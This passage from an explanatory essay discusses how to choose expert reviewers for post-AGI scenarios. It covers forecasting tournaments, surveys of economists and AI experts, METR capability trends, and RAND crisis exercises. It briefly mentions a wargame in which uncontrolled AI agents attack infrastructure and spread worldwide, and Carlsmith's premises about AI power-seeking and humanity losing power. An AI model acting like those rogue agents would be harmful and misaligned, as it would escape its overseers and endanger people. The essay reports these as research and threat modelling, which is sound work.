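This is the most important result for anyone choosing reviewers. Organisers can't test people on the distant future, so they would like to test them on the near future and trust whoever does best. In this tournament, accuracy on near-term questions gave no reason to side with either the sceptics or the worried forecasters. A panel of the most accurate quarter would have had much the same views on long-run risk as a panel of the least accurate quarter. The result also weakens a common argument for deferring to superforecasters about AI, that they have proven skill and the experts don't, because the experts were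 just as accurate on the near-term questions.

The organisers compared people's short-run accuracy with their opinions about 2100, since nobody knows who is right about 2100. The results therefore don't show that short-run accuracy is unrelated to being right about the long run. The most accurate people may still have the best long-run judgement on average, even though they don't all hold the same view.

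The accuracy scores also rest on only 38 questions. If luck accounts for much of the variation in scores, it will hide part of any real relationship between skill and views. With 169 people, a measured correlation of zero has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way. Suppose that only 30% of the variation in scores came from real differences in skill. The true correlation between skill and views could then be nearly 0.28 (0.15 divided by the square root of 0.3) without showing up. Even so, differences in skill would explain only about 8% of the variation in views, which is too little to settle a disagreement between estimates of 0.12% and 20%.

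The mixture of subjects is a bigger problem. A score that combines hydrogen prices, nuclear weapons and language models may be a poor measure of someone's judgement of AI. On the four AI questions, the experts, who were more worried about AI, did better. People who are more accurate about AI may also tend to worry more about it, but four closely related questions can't establish that. The questions also cover only how fast AI improves. Both sides in the 2023 project already expected powerful AI this century, and few of the cruxes they considered about AI's abilities would have changed their views much. A sceptic who was wrong about the Olympiad could accept the error and still doubt that AI will kill everyone.

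An organiser can still use forecasting records to screen reviewers, since the gap between participants and the public was large. The records are much less useful for choosing between two good forecasters who disagree about what happens after AGI. The organiser then has to read their reasons and check any that don't depend on the far future.

The next group of questions resolves in 2030, and some are closer to what a post-AGI scenario would describe, such as what share of people in rich countries are in the labour force. The results will also show whether people whose forecasts were accurate over eight years have different views on long-run risk. On one question, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. The answer may depend as much on his definition of AGI as on the technology.

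## Economists, AI experts and superforecasters on the same three scenarios

In the small project that followed the tournament, the sceptics and the worried participants both expected powerful AI this century but disagreed about its effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked a larger and more varied group about AI progress and its effects separately. They described three levels of AI that the world might reach by the end of 2030, and asked how likely each was and what would happen to the US economy under each. Economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered between October 2025 and February 2026.

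The table gives two of the abilities in each scenario, followed by each group's average probability.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs AI can do | Half of those that take a person a day | Almost all of those that take five days | All, better than any freelancer |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |
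| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| AI experts | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how quickly companies would use it and whether governments would let them. In the rapid scenario, AI is better than people at most mental and physical tasks and can finish years of research in months or days. That is close to AGI, so a forecast for 2050 in this scenario describes a society about 20 years after AGI.

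### Who answered

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 147 of them, about 3%, completed the survey. Removing people who didn't meet the criteria left 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 policy researchers, or 121 in total. Of the 54 superforecasters they contacted, 38 took part, as did 401 of 1,395 members of the public.

The researchers found economists through publications on AI, growth and technology, conference programmes, and the staff lists of the top 100 economics departments. They also invited Nobel laureates and other famous economists, but only two of them are in the final sample. The summary for general readers, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), calls the 69 economists in the sample "leading". That description is generous, because most had not published in the discipline's top five journals,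 although 58% had at least 1,000 citations.

The survey took eight hours on average. Economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour for between five and ten hours, superforecasters earned $60 an hour, and members of the public received $30 or $40 in total. The best written reasons also won prizes. Senior people at AI companies can presumably earn far more than $100 an hour, which may be one reason so few of them took part.

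The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, and only 35% were from North America, although the questions were about the United States. Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences. For example, if North Americans were half of those invited but a third of those who answered, each of their answers would count one and a half times. Reweighting changed the results only slightly. The groups of AI experts were too small to reweight.

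Reweighting can't correct for beliefs that affect who replies. In Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a superforecaster who took part suspects that the AI company employees who answered were the ones who had seen the least impact from AI. Only 30 people from a list of 2,209 names (including some duplicates) completed the survey. The bias could also go the other way, since someone who expects AI to transform the economy has more reason to spend eight hours thinking about it.

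Karger and colleagues also checked whether each person's answers were consistent. The probabilities of the three scenarios had to add up to 100%, and the forecasts for the scenarios had to be compatible with the overall forecast. For example, someone who expects growth of 2%, 3% and 4% in the three scenarios can't consistently expect 5% overall. The researchers let people whose answers failed the check revise them, and the revisions changed the group results only slightly. A check like this could have flagged the answers of the superforecaster who seems to have misread the conditional questions about Carlsmith's premises.

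### Growth in 2050 if AI progress is rapid

Each respondent gave a best guess for US growth, a low figure that growth had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. The table gives forecasts of average annual growth from 2045 to 2049 in the rapid scenario.

| Group | Median best guess | Median low and high figures | Middle half of best guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
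| Economists | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% | 3.0% to 4.5% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% | 2.6% to 5.0% |
| Public | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% | 3.1% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% | 3.1% to 10.0% |

The AI experts' median is 1.8 percentage points above the economists', but the middle half of the AI experts' best guesses spans almost seven points. This illustrates Karger and colleagues' conclusion that there is more disagreement within groups than between them.

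The economists forecast growth of 2.5% without assuming any scenario. Their forecast for the rapid scenario implies a US economy worth $54.7 trillion in 2050 instead of $43.7 trillion. They also expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work, down from 62% today, and Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall to AI. The economists expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth, as they last did in 1939. These are large changes, but every group's median growth forecast was far below the 30% a year that Davidson had examined.

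The economists gave several reasons for expecting so little extra growth from such capable machines. Many pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build. An ageing population, trade wars or falling immigration could offset some of the gains. Some thought rapid progress might even reduce growth, through social unrest, war or large numbers of people leaving work.

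Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect a burst of scientific discoveries. A few doubted that US GDP would still be a useful measure, or that the United States would still exist. One economist entered 20% growth to represent "material utopia for all" but thought such numbers were becoming meaningless.

Bayesian Investor had forecast 32% annual growth from 2030 to 2050, which would make the economy about 258 times as large by the end of that period. At the superforecasters' overall median of 2.5%, it would be 1.6 times as large. Both forecasts come from people with excellent records on short-run questions.

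### Splitting the disagreement into parts

People may disagree about future growth because they disagree about AI or because they disagree about economics. To find out which matters more, Karger and colleagues used a variance decomposition, which divides the total spread of forecasts into parts with different causes. They illustrate it with two invented forecasters, A and B, who forecast growth in 2030. The figures after "±" are standard deviations, which measure how unsure each forecaster is.

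| | Chance of rapid scenario | Growth if rapid | Growth if slow or moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8% ± 0.9 | 2% ± 0.6 |
| B | 10% | 6% ± 0.9 | 2.4% ± 0.6 |

Suppose you repeatedly toss a coin to pick A or B, pick a scenario using that person's probabilities, and then draw a growth rate from that person's forecast for the scenario. A quarter of the draws will be for the rapid scenario. Four in five of those will come from A, who thinks the scenario is four times as likely as B does, so the average growth rate in the rapid draws is 7.6%. The average in the other draws is 2.24%. The gap is 5.36 percentage points, and its square is 28.7.

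Four things then contribute to the variance of the growth rates:

1. A and B are each unsure how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario. The squares of their standard deviations are 0.81 for the rapid scenario and 0.36 otherwise. Weighting these by 25% and 75% gives 0.47.
2. They disagree about the effects of AI, by 2 points in the rapid scenario and 0.4 points otherwise. With the same weighting of the scenarios, this contributes 0.19.
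3. Each is unsure which scenario will happen. The variance of a yes-or-no event with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24 for A and 0.09 for B. The average, 0.165, multiplied by 28.7 is 4.74.
4. They disagree about which scenario will happen. Each one's probability is 15 percentage points from their average of 25%. The square of 0.15 is 0.0225, and multiplying it by 28.7 gives 0.65.

The total is 6.05. The table compares A and B with the real respondents, for whom Karger and colleagues also combined the slow and moderate scenarios.

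| Share of the variance | A and B | Economists on growth in 2030 | Economists on growth in 2050 | AI experts on the labour force in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual uncertainty within scenarios | 7.8% | 78.7% | 75.3% | 34.0% |
| Disagreement about effects within scenarios | 3.1% | 16.1% | 19.4% | 61.7% |
| Individual uncertainty about which scenario comes | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| Disagreement about which scenario comes | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

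Most of the spread in the economists' 2030 growth forecasts came from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between them. Within a scenario, an economist's own uncertainty had a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, while economists' average forecasts differed by about 0.6 points. Their disagreement was overwhelmingly about how AI would affect growth.

The AI experts' forecasts of work in 2050 differed considerably from one another. In the rapid scenario, the middle half of their best guesses for the share of adults in the labour force ran from 44% to 61%. Disagreement about effects was larger than everything else combined.

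These results leave out people whose low, middle and high figures were mathematically inconsistent. For growth in 2030, this excluded 7% of economists and 22% of AI experts.

### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite in *Forecasts of AI and Economic Growth* (2025), writing that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". In his view, people who expect modest growth mostly expect modest AI, and would expect much more growth if they thought very capable AI was coming. Karger and colleagues reject this because disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for only 0.3% of the variance.

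However, economists do disagree about how likely rapid progress is. A quarter of them gave it less than 7%, and another quarter gave it at least 20%. This disagreement contributes little to the variance because, on average, they thought rapid progress would make little difference to growth. The published variances imply that they expected 2030 growth to be only about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the other two combined. The decomposition squares this gap, so if they had expected a gap of ten points, the same disagreement about probabilities would have contributed about 100 times as much, or roughly twice as much as their present disagreement about effects.

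Cunningham and Karger may therefore both be right, but about different people. For those who think AGI would transform the economy, the main question is whether it will arrive. The economists in this survey mostly didn't expect such a transformation, so AGI's arrival matters less to their forecasts.

Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about AI, because economists differed most over the probability of the slow one, with the middle half of their estimates running from 17% to 60%. But their median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress by 2030 were only 0.6 points apart. Separating the two would therefore probably raise the share of variance explained by disagreement about which scenario will occur by only one or two percentage points, which is still far below 16.1%.

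Karger and colleagues acknowledge that each scenario combines many abilities, so two people who both assume "rapid progress" may imagine different machines. One might picture brilliant software with clumsy robots, while the other pictures robots that can do everything. The decomposition would misclassify this disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think the effect is small because the written reasons seldom departed from the scenarios in wildly different ways. The most common change was to assume faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

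That defence is fairly convincing for 2030 but much less so for 2050. The scenarios specify what AI can do at the end of 2030 and leave the next 20 years open. One economist may expect progress to stop soon afterwards and another may expect it to accelerate, and both would be answering the question correctly. The forecaster Bayesian Investor expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s whether progress to 2030 was moderate or rapid, with the scenario changing the date by only a couple of years. The conditional questions about 2050 therefore didn't separate this forecaster's beliefs about AI from their beliefs about economics.

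Bayesian Investor also doubts that AI's abilities can be separated from its adoption over such long periods. If AI can start and run companies, its abilities partly determine how quickly it spreads, whereas economists usually treat adoption as something people and companies do at their own pace. An economist who expects AI to spread slowly because electricity did needs to explain why firms run mostly by AI would adopt new technology just as slowly.

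Another limitation of the 2050 figures is that Karger and colleagues capped growth rates at 10% in the pooled distributions to stop a few extreme answers from dominating the variance. In the rapid scenario, about a quarter of AI experts gave best guesses of 10% or more. With the cap, a forecast of 32% growth counts almost the same as one of 10%, although the difference between them is one of the largest disagreements in the debate.

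### Similar minds or the same chart?

Even if groups differ less than their members do, a reviewer's discipline may still matter. All the respondents saw the same historical data, displayed prominently next to the questions, and this may have brought the groups' forecasts closer together. People who see a number just before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Karger and colleagues suggest that over-anchoring might explain why the forecasts were so far below those of some people in the AI industry, and Bayesian Investor makes the same complaint.

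The forecasts were probably anchored to recent growth, which had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years. Without assuming a scenario, all four groups had median forecasts of 2.4% or 2.5% for 2030. Economists are supposed to know more about growth than the public, so it is suspicious that the two groups gave almost the same answer.

Karger and colleagues collected nine published forecasts from other professional forecasters. Eight of them put growth for 2025 to 2029 between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the two that extend to the late 2040s put growth in that period at 1.3% and 1.6%. The economists in the survey forecast 2.5% for both periods. They may have expected more from AI than the other forecasters did, but even in the slow scenario they forecast 2% growth in 2050, which is higher than both long-range forecasts. The chart may have raised their forecasts for the slow scenario as well as lowered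 their forecasts for the rapid one.

Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because the economists changed their answers between scenarios. Their median for 2030 rose from 2.0% with slow progress to 3.3% with rapid progress. The groups also disagreed more where the past was a poorer guide. Their medians for 2030 without a scenario were within 0.1 percentage points of each other, but their medians for 2050 with rapid progress ranged from 3.5% to 5.3%. There would be no obvious reason for this wider spread if all the groups had thought alike.

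The sample isn't a good test of how discipline affects forecasts either. Of the 69 economists, 24 came from the group working on AI and 43 from the group working on growth and technology. They have probably read many of the same papers as the AI policy researchers. Labour historians or development economists might have given quite different answers. The AI experts' median is also imprecise because there were so few of them. Its 95% confidence interval for the rapid scenario in 2050 is 3.5% to 7.0%, compared with 3.0% to 4.0% for economists.

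The results are good evidence that knowing someone's profession doesn't help much in predicting their growth forecast, but weak evidence that the professions have nothing different to contribute, especially since people can reach the same number for different reasons. For example, superforecasters mainly cited historical growth, while AI policy researchers were the most likely to mention an investment bubble. To measure the effect of the charts, a future survey could hide them from a randomly chosen half of each group.

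### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A second survey is a partial check on these results. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a project that surveys the same people every month for three years. In February 2026, LEAP gave a shortened version of the economic survey to 231 experts: 54 economists, 51 computer scientists, and 126 people from AI companies and policy research. It was also answered by 55 superforecasters and 706 members of the public. The table gives their median answers for the rapid scenario.

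| | Economists | Computer scientists | AI industry and policy experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2030 | 3.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Growth in 2050 | 4.0% | 5.5% | 6.0% | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| Adults in the labour force in 2050 | 55% | 50% | 52% | 56% | 60% |

The best evidence that discipline has some effect on forecasts comes from the computer scientists, whom the first survey didn't include as a group. They expected growth in 2030 to be two percentage points higher than the economists did. A quarter of them expected 30% of adults or fewer to be in the labour force by 2050, and the equivalent figure for economists was 47%. The two groups' forecasts still overlapped a lot, and computer scientists may be less familiar with how slowly economies usually change.

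The larger group of AI industry and policy experts had a median growth forecast for 2050 of 6.0%, close to the 5.3% in the first survey. This makes it less likely that the low response rate produced the first result by accident. Self-selection could still have skewed both results, since people also had to volunteer for LEAP.

The economists on the panel gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%, compared with 10% in the first survey. The difference may be due to newer AI systems or to surveying different economists. But their forecast of growth if rapid progress happened was only slightly higher than in the first survey.

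The panel has since used the slow and rapid scenarios for other questions. In its ninth wave, from May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10% if progress to 2030 was rapid and 2% if it was slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also reports that experts gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if progress was rapid.

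The tenth wave followed in June and July. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected growth in advanced economies to reach 5% in 2050 if progress was rapid, and saw a one in ten chance of 10% or more. Growth in developing economies would stay close to 6%, partly because robots might bring manufacturing back to rich countries. The experts expected life satisfaction to stay almost the same.

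These forecasts might help someone writing a post-AGI scenario. But as with the medians for Carlsmith's premises, each may come from a different person, so a writer who copied them all could be combining parts of many people's predictions.

The panel's numbers are also easy to misread as probabilities. LEAP asked its members what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. Someone who is certain that a fifth of the panel will choose "rapid" should therefore answer 20%, even if they see no chance of it being the most popular choice. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as probabilities, then corrected both the announcement and the report after readers of its *Introducing LEAP* objected.

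Another complaint came from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in how people see them. The institute had described superforecasters as the most "bullish" group about automated forecasting because they expected AI to beat their score on a forecasting benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that many who gave early dates also thought the milestone would mean little, which the dates alone don't show. The benchmark uses a fixed human score from 2024, many of its questions suit computers, and AI systems get repeated attempts.

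### How close software already is

Respondents were judging AI at the end of 2030, but some evidence about the software milestones is already available. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey wave in which the panel forecast this measure too.

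In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, or about eight hours. By METR's measure, AI has passed that milestone four years early. But METR's tasks aren't a random sample of freelance work, and a client who keeps changing the instructions may be harder to satisfy than an automatic test.

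The moderate scenario requires AI to do almost all jobs that take five days, or about 40 hours. METR found that the length of tasks models complete half the time was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would complete half of 40-hour tasks within about two months, but completing almost all of them would take much longer. If the tasks that models almost always complete are a tenth as long as those they complete half the time, models would reach 40 hours after about 14 months, in early 2028. If those tasks are a hundredth as long, it would take until early 2029. Both dates are well before the end of 2030, although nobody knows whether the trend will last.

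The rapid scenario requires AI to outperform every freelance software engineer. METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks, which is a step in that direction but a lower standard. These results also don't measure whether a robot can unload a dishwasher. By 2030 the world could have the software of the rapid scenario and the robots of the slow one, and a panel would have to decide which scenario fits better.

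The slow scenario now looks less likely than the 39% economists gave it, at least for software. But even if METR's results persuaded every economist in the survey that rapid progress is coming, most of their disagreement about growth would remain.

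## What each discipline can check in a post-AGI scenario

None of the organisers in the seven cases so far split a scenario into separate claims and sent each one to a specialist. The table compares what they did instead.

| Case | Who judged | How organisers chose them | What they judged | Spread of answers | Could anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock's 25-year forecasts | 47 specialists and generalists | Past work on the subject, with generalists for comparison | Nuclear tests and border changes | For countries that went nuclear, specialists averaged 72%, generalists 52% | Yes |
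| Sandia's waste panel | 16 people in four teams | Nominations, then ratings by three professors | Societies over 10,000 years | Intrusion risk of 8% for one team, 41% for another | No |
| 2022 worldbuilding contest | Unnamed judges | Not published | 144 scenarios set in 2045 | Not published | No |
| Growth report | Eight reviewers, mostly economists | Unclear | The case for 30% growth | "Very unlikely" to plausible for decades | Not yet |
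| Power-seeking report | 12 reviewers, 21 superforecasters | Some for expected disagreement, others for background or forecasting record | Six premises about AI by 2070 | 0.00002% to over 77% among reviewers | Not yet |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 89 superforecasters, 80 experts | Forecasting records or work on the risks | Risks by 2100 | Medians of 0.38% and 3% for extinction from AI | Short-run questions only |
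| Survey on AI and the economy | 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters, 401 members of the public | Publications, jobs or forecasting records | The US economy under three levels of AI | Group medians of 3.5% to 5.3% growth in 2050 with rapid progress | Partly, from 2030 |

How much experts' answers differ depends partly on whom the organisers invite and what they show them. Open Philanthropy invited some of Carlsmith's reviewers because it expected them to disagree, and everyone in the economic survey saw the same chart of past growth.

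The most useful contributions were often narrow, such as Korinek's question about whose consumption GDP counts. This is a reason to review scenarios claim by claim, but nobody has tested that method on a post-AGI scenario. Its success would depend on what each discipline knows and how much of that knowledge would still hold after AGI.

### Economists

Economists can check whether a scenario's quantities are consistent with each other, for example whether its investment could support its growth. Jones and Korinek both found problems in the growth argument that readers can verify for themselves. Economists' forecasts deserve less trust, since their median forecast for growth in 2030 was almost the same as the public's.

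Most of what economists know about wages comes from economies where employers needed people to get work done. To predict what happens when that changes, economists need to know which tasks AI will take over. *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a theory of AI capabilities among the things researchers still need.

Threshold 2030, a two-day conference in Boston in October 2024, tried to get round this problem by telling economists what to assume. Convergence Analysis, which researches AI scenarios, and the forecasting website Metaculus brought together 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters. The participants assessed the economic effects of three scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from modest improvements on existing systems to powerful general agents. The organisers published over 100 pages of the participants' writing and results, so readers can examine the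 reasoning as well as the conclusions.

Karger and colleagues later used a similar design in their economic survey, although economists could still picture different machines.

### Historians

A historian can check whether a claimed precedent happened and how long it took. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) cites the economic historian Robert Allen's finding that workers' productivity rose early in the Industrial Revolution but their real wages did not. Wages began to keep up with productivity only after about 1850. A scenario that cites the Industrial Revolution as a precedent but has wages rising from the first year of AGI does not match that precedent. If the delay was about 60 years and AI made everything happen ten times as fast, workers would still wait about six years for their wages to start keeping up.

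Wages eventually rose in the 19th century partly because new technology created new tasks for people, which economists call the reinstatement effect. AGI could remove this effect by doing the new tasks too. The historian would still be right about the 19th century, but wages might never rise after AGI.

A reader commenting on Transformer, a publication about AI, objects to historical analogies altogether, arguing that earlier machines saved labour but AI threatens the scarcity of human thinking. The commenter adds that a fear isn't unfounded just because it resembles an old one, since Plato was wrong about writing but critics of social media algorithms were essentially right. This is a good objection to historians who predict the outcome of AGI from the outcome of steam power, but historians can still point out when a writer has the facts about steam power wrong.

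Historians can also ask who benefits from an analogy. The blog post *Using History to Think About Generative AI* discusses how OpenAI has used historical analogies to win over investors and policymakers. It also recommends an article by the business historians Niall MacKenzie, Stephanie Decker and Christina Lubinski, who draw on the sociologist Jens Beckert's work on imagined futures in capitalism.

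There is little direct evidence of how well historians review scenarios. Sandia's futures panel included one historian, Maris Vinovskis, and there were no historians among the eight people whose reviews of the growth report are public.

### Security analysts

Security analysts know who in a government can act, what officials are likely to know, and which responses rule out others. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, a US research organisation, that drew on this knowledge. Players acted as the US president's senior national security advisers. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

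The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to do both. A scenario in which the US retaliates therefore has to include who the president believed was responsible, and a security analyst would notice if that was missing.

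RAND chose players for their careers and knowledge. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts. RAND has since run many more of these exercises, and Girven, who works on the project, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises about viruses designed with AI, with 119 participants. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 games of a different exercise, in which facilitators saw races to build AI destabilise the simulated world. These patterns are the organisers' observations and don't show how closely individual players agreed.

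RAND set its crisis 12 to 18 months ahead and told players to assume that technology and world politics had not changed much. The exercises therefore draw on knowledge of today's governments facing a new threat. Five years after AGI, officials might have minutes to decide instead of days, or might leave the decision to an AI.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues measured experts' choices more formally in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They put 107 national security experts into 21 teams and gave them a crisis near Taiwan in which the US had a new AI weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy, its crew's training and, later, whether China wanted to escalate. China's behaviour affected the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no statistically clear effect.

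Security experts may pay more attention to the adversary than to how well the AI works, which would be a serious weakness in a reviewer of AGI scenarios. But 21 teams are too few to tell. Even if nine of ten teams with an accurate weapon let it fire automatically and only five of 11 with an inaccurate one did, the difference would not be significant at the 5% level on a standard test (Fisher's exact test).

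Games have their own biases. War on the Rocks, a publication on military strategy, warns that players' backgrounds skew results in ways that are hard to measure, and that games put more pressure on players to act than real life does. An analyst who has learned mostly from games may therefore find a cautious government less plausible than they should.

### Machine-learning researchers

Machine-learning researchers can judge whether a scenario's AI could work as the writer describes, whether people could train it that way, and whether they could detect its failures. They may not be able to judge AI designed by other AI systems using methods that don't exist yet.

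AI researchers' forecasts of when AGI will arrive have depended heavily on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One randomly chosen group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and its combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. Another group answered almost the same question about every occupation, and its forecast reached 50% in 2116. A scenario set in 2060 would therefore take place 13 years after AGI by the first forecast and 56 years before it by the second.

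Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap between the occupations group and the tasks group. The occupations group had thought about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before answering. Only the tasks group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Wording also affected the expected wait for machines that can do every task. Respondents who were asked when the chance would reach 50% gave an average of 17 years, while the answers of those who were asked to estimate the chance by given years implied 34.

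*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) had also found that question wording affected answers in a 2019 survey. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could have experiences, again gave some respondents fixed dates and others fixed probabilities.

The combined forecast for tasks moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but researchers' answers about what would follow hardly changed between 2016 and 2023. Each time, their median estimate was a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of such AI and an 80% chance within 30 years. They may have learned a lot about the speed of AI progress from the release of ChatGPT, but apparently not about what would follow, which is what a post-AGI scenario describes.

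Grace and colleagues also asked researchers which occupation would be among the last that AI could fully take over, and the most common category of answer was computing and mathematics. The researchers may be right, or they may know the hard parts of their own work better than those of other people's work. Reviewers from other fields could misjudge their own work in the same way.

### Philosophers

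Philosophers can check whether a scenario uses a word in the same sense throughout and whether its conclusions follow from its premises. They can also explain what would make an outcome good or bad, which helps in assessing claims like Carlsmith's last premise, that humanity permanently losing power would be a catastrophe. But their concepts were made for humans and may not fit a world with AGI. For example, "one person, one vote" is hard to apply if some persons are programs that can copy themselves.

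Arguments such as Thorstad's criticism of the case for power-seeking are more useful than philosophers' probabilities, which varied enormously among Carlsmith's reviewers.

Some questions that sound philosophical also need evidence from other fields. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) calls these "hybridized" questions and gives free will as an example, because neuroscientists and psychologists now have evidence about it. Whether an AI can suffer is probably another. A philosopher can say what suffering would require, but may not know whether a particular system meets those requirements.

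### Generalist forecasters

Good forecasters can compare a scenario's probabilities with base rates and spot conditional forecasts that contradict the overall forecast. But there is no base rate for what happens to a society after AGI. In the persuasion tournament, participants' short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk.

Forecasters may be more useful for writing the questions than for answering them. Grace and colleagues cite an earlier finding that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of unlikely events and their odds. A forecaster can notice that kind of problem in a question before anyone answers it.

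### Choosing between two experts

Reviewers from the same discipline may still disagree, and the writer may not know enough to decide between them. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

Goldman thinks a track record of correct predictions may be the best evidence a novice has for deciding which experts to trust. Few people can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check an astronomer's prediction. Nobody has had a chance to build such a record on societies after AGI.

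A reviewer's credentials help only if the claim belongs to the field that awarded them. The number of experts on each side can also mislead, because some may have copied others. Suppose reviewers are twice as likely to call a claim flawed if it is flawed than if it is sound. If three reviewers independently call it flawed, the odds that it is flawed are multiplied by eight, but if two of them copied the third, the odds only double.

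A novice can check interests more easily. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research, which found that 38% of the studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Someone who works for an AI company has an obvious interest in scenarios about AI's benefits, and someone raising money to prevent AI disasters has an obvious interest in scenarios about its dangers.

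The novice is left with the experts' arguments, and even without following all of them may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other ignores several. Goldman counts this as indirect evidence of expertise, but warns that a practised debater can look better informed than they are. A novice can more easily judge how well each expert answers objections from a written exchange like the one between Jones and Davidson than from two separate verdicts.

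An expert can also stray into another field without realising it. Ballantyne's example is Linus Pauling, a Nobel-winning chemist who promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for disease. Ballantyne argues that experts who lack another field's evidence or skills should usually acquire them or stop giving confident answers to questions that require them. He still allows them to make if-then claims. An economist can say "if AI does 90% of the work, wages will fall" without knowing whether AI will do that much.

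Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who decides where one field ends and another begins. This is a particular problem for life after AGI, because no discipline has an established claim to the subject.

"Interactional expertise" can help experts work across these boundaries. It means knowing a field well enough to discuss it fluently with the people who practise it, even if you can't do their work. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans introduced the term in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), and they argue in *Expertise Revisited I* (2015) that peer review would be impossible without this expertise.

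Their best example is an argument Collins had with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to detect gravitational waves. Physicists had tested a 40-metre prototype and were planning detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that the prototype's noise was already low enough and that only the extra length was still needed. Collins, who had spent years among the physicists, asked whether the large detectors would have the same configuration as the prototype. They wouldn't, and Barish agreed that the change could introduce new noise, although he considered this a technical problem and not a fundamental one. A reviewer can similarly ask what else changes besides the size in a scenario that scales up today's world.

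A writer in Physics World disagrees about peer review and thinks a physicist from another speciality would be a better referee than a fluent sociologist. But both kinds of referee can learn from people who work in the field. Collins and Evans suggest that someone who can talk about a field but doesn't work in it will lose that fluency without regular contact with its practitioners. There are no practitioners of life after AGI, so nobody can be fluent in it. A reviewer can at least be fluent in a second present-day field. An economist who has spent years talking to AI researchers is probably a better choice than a more famous one who hasn't.

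### Sorting the claims in one scenario

Consider this invented scenario:

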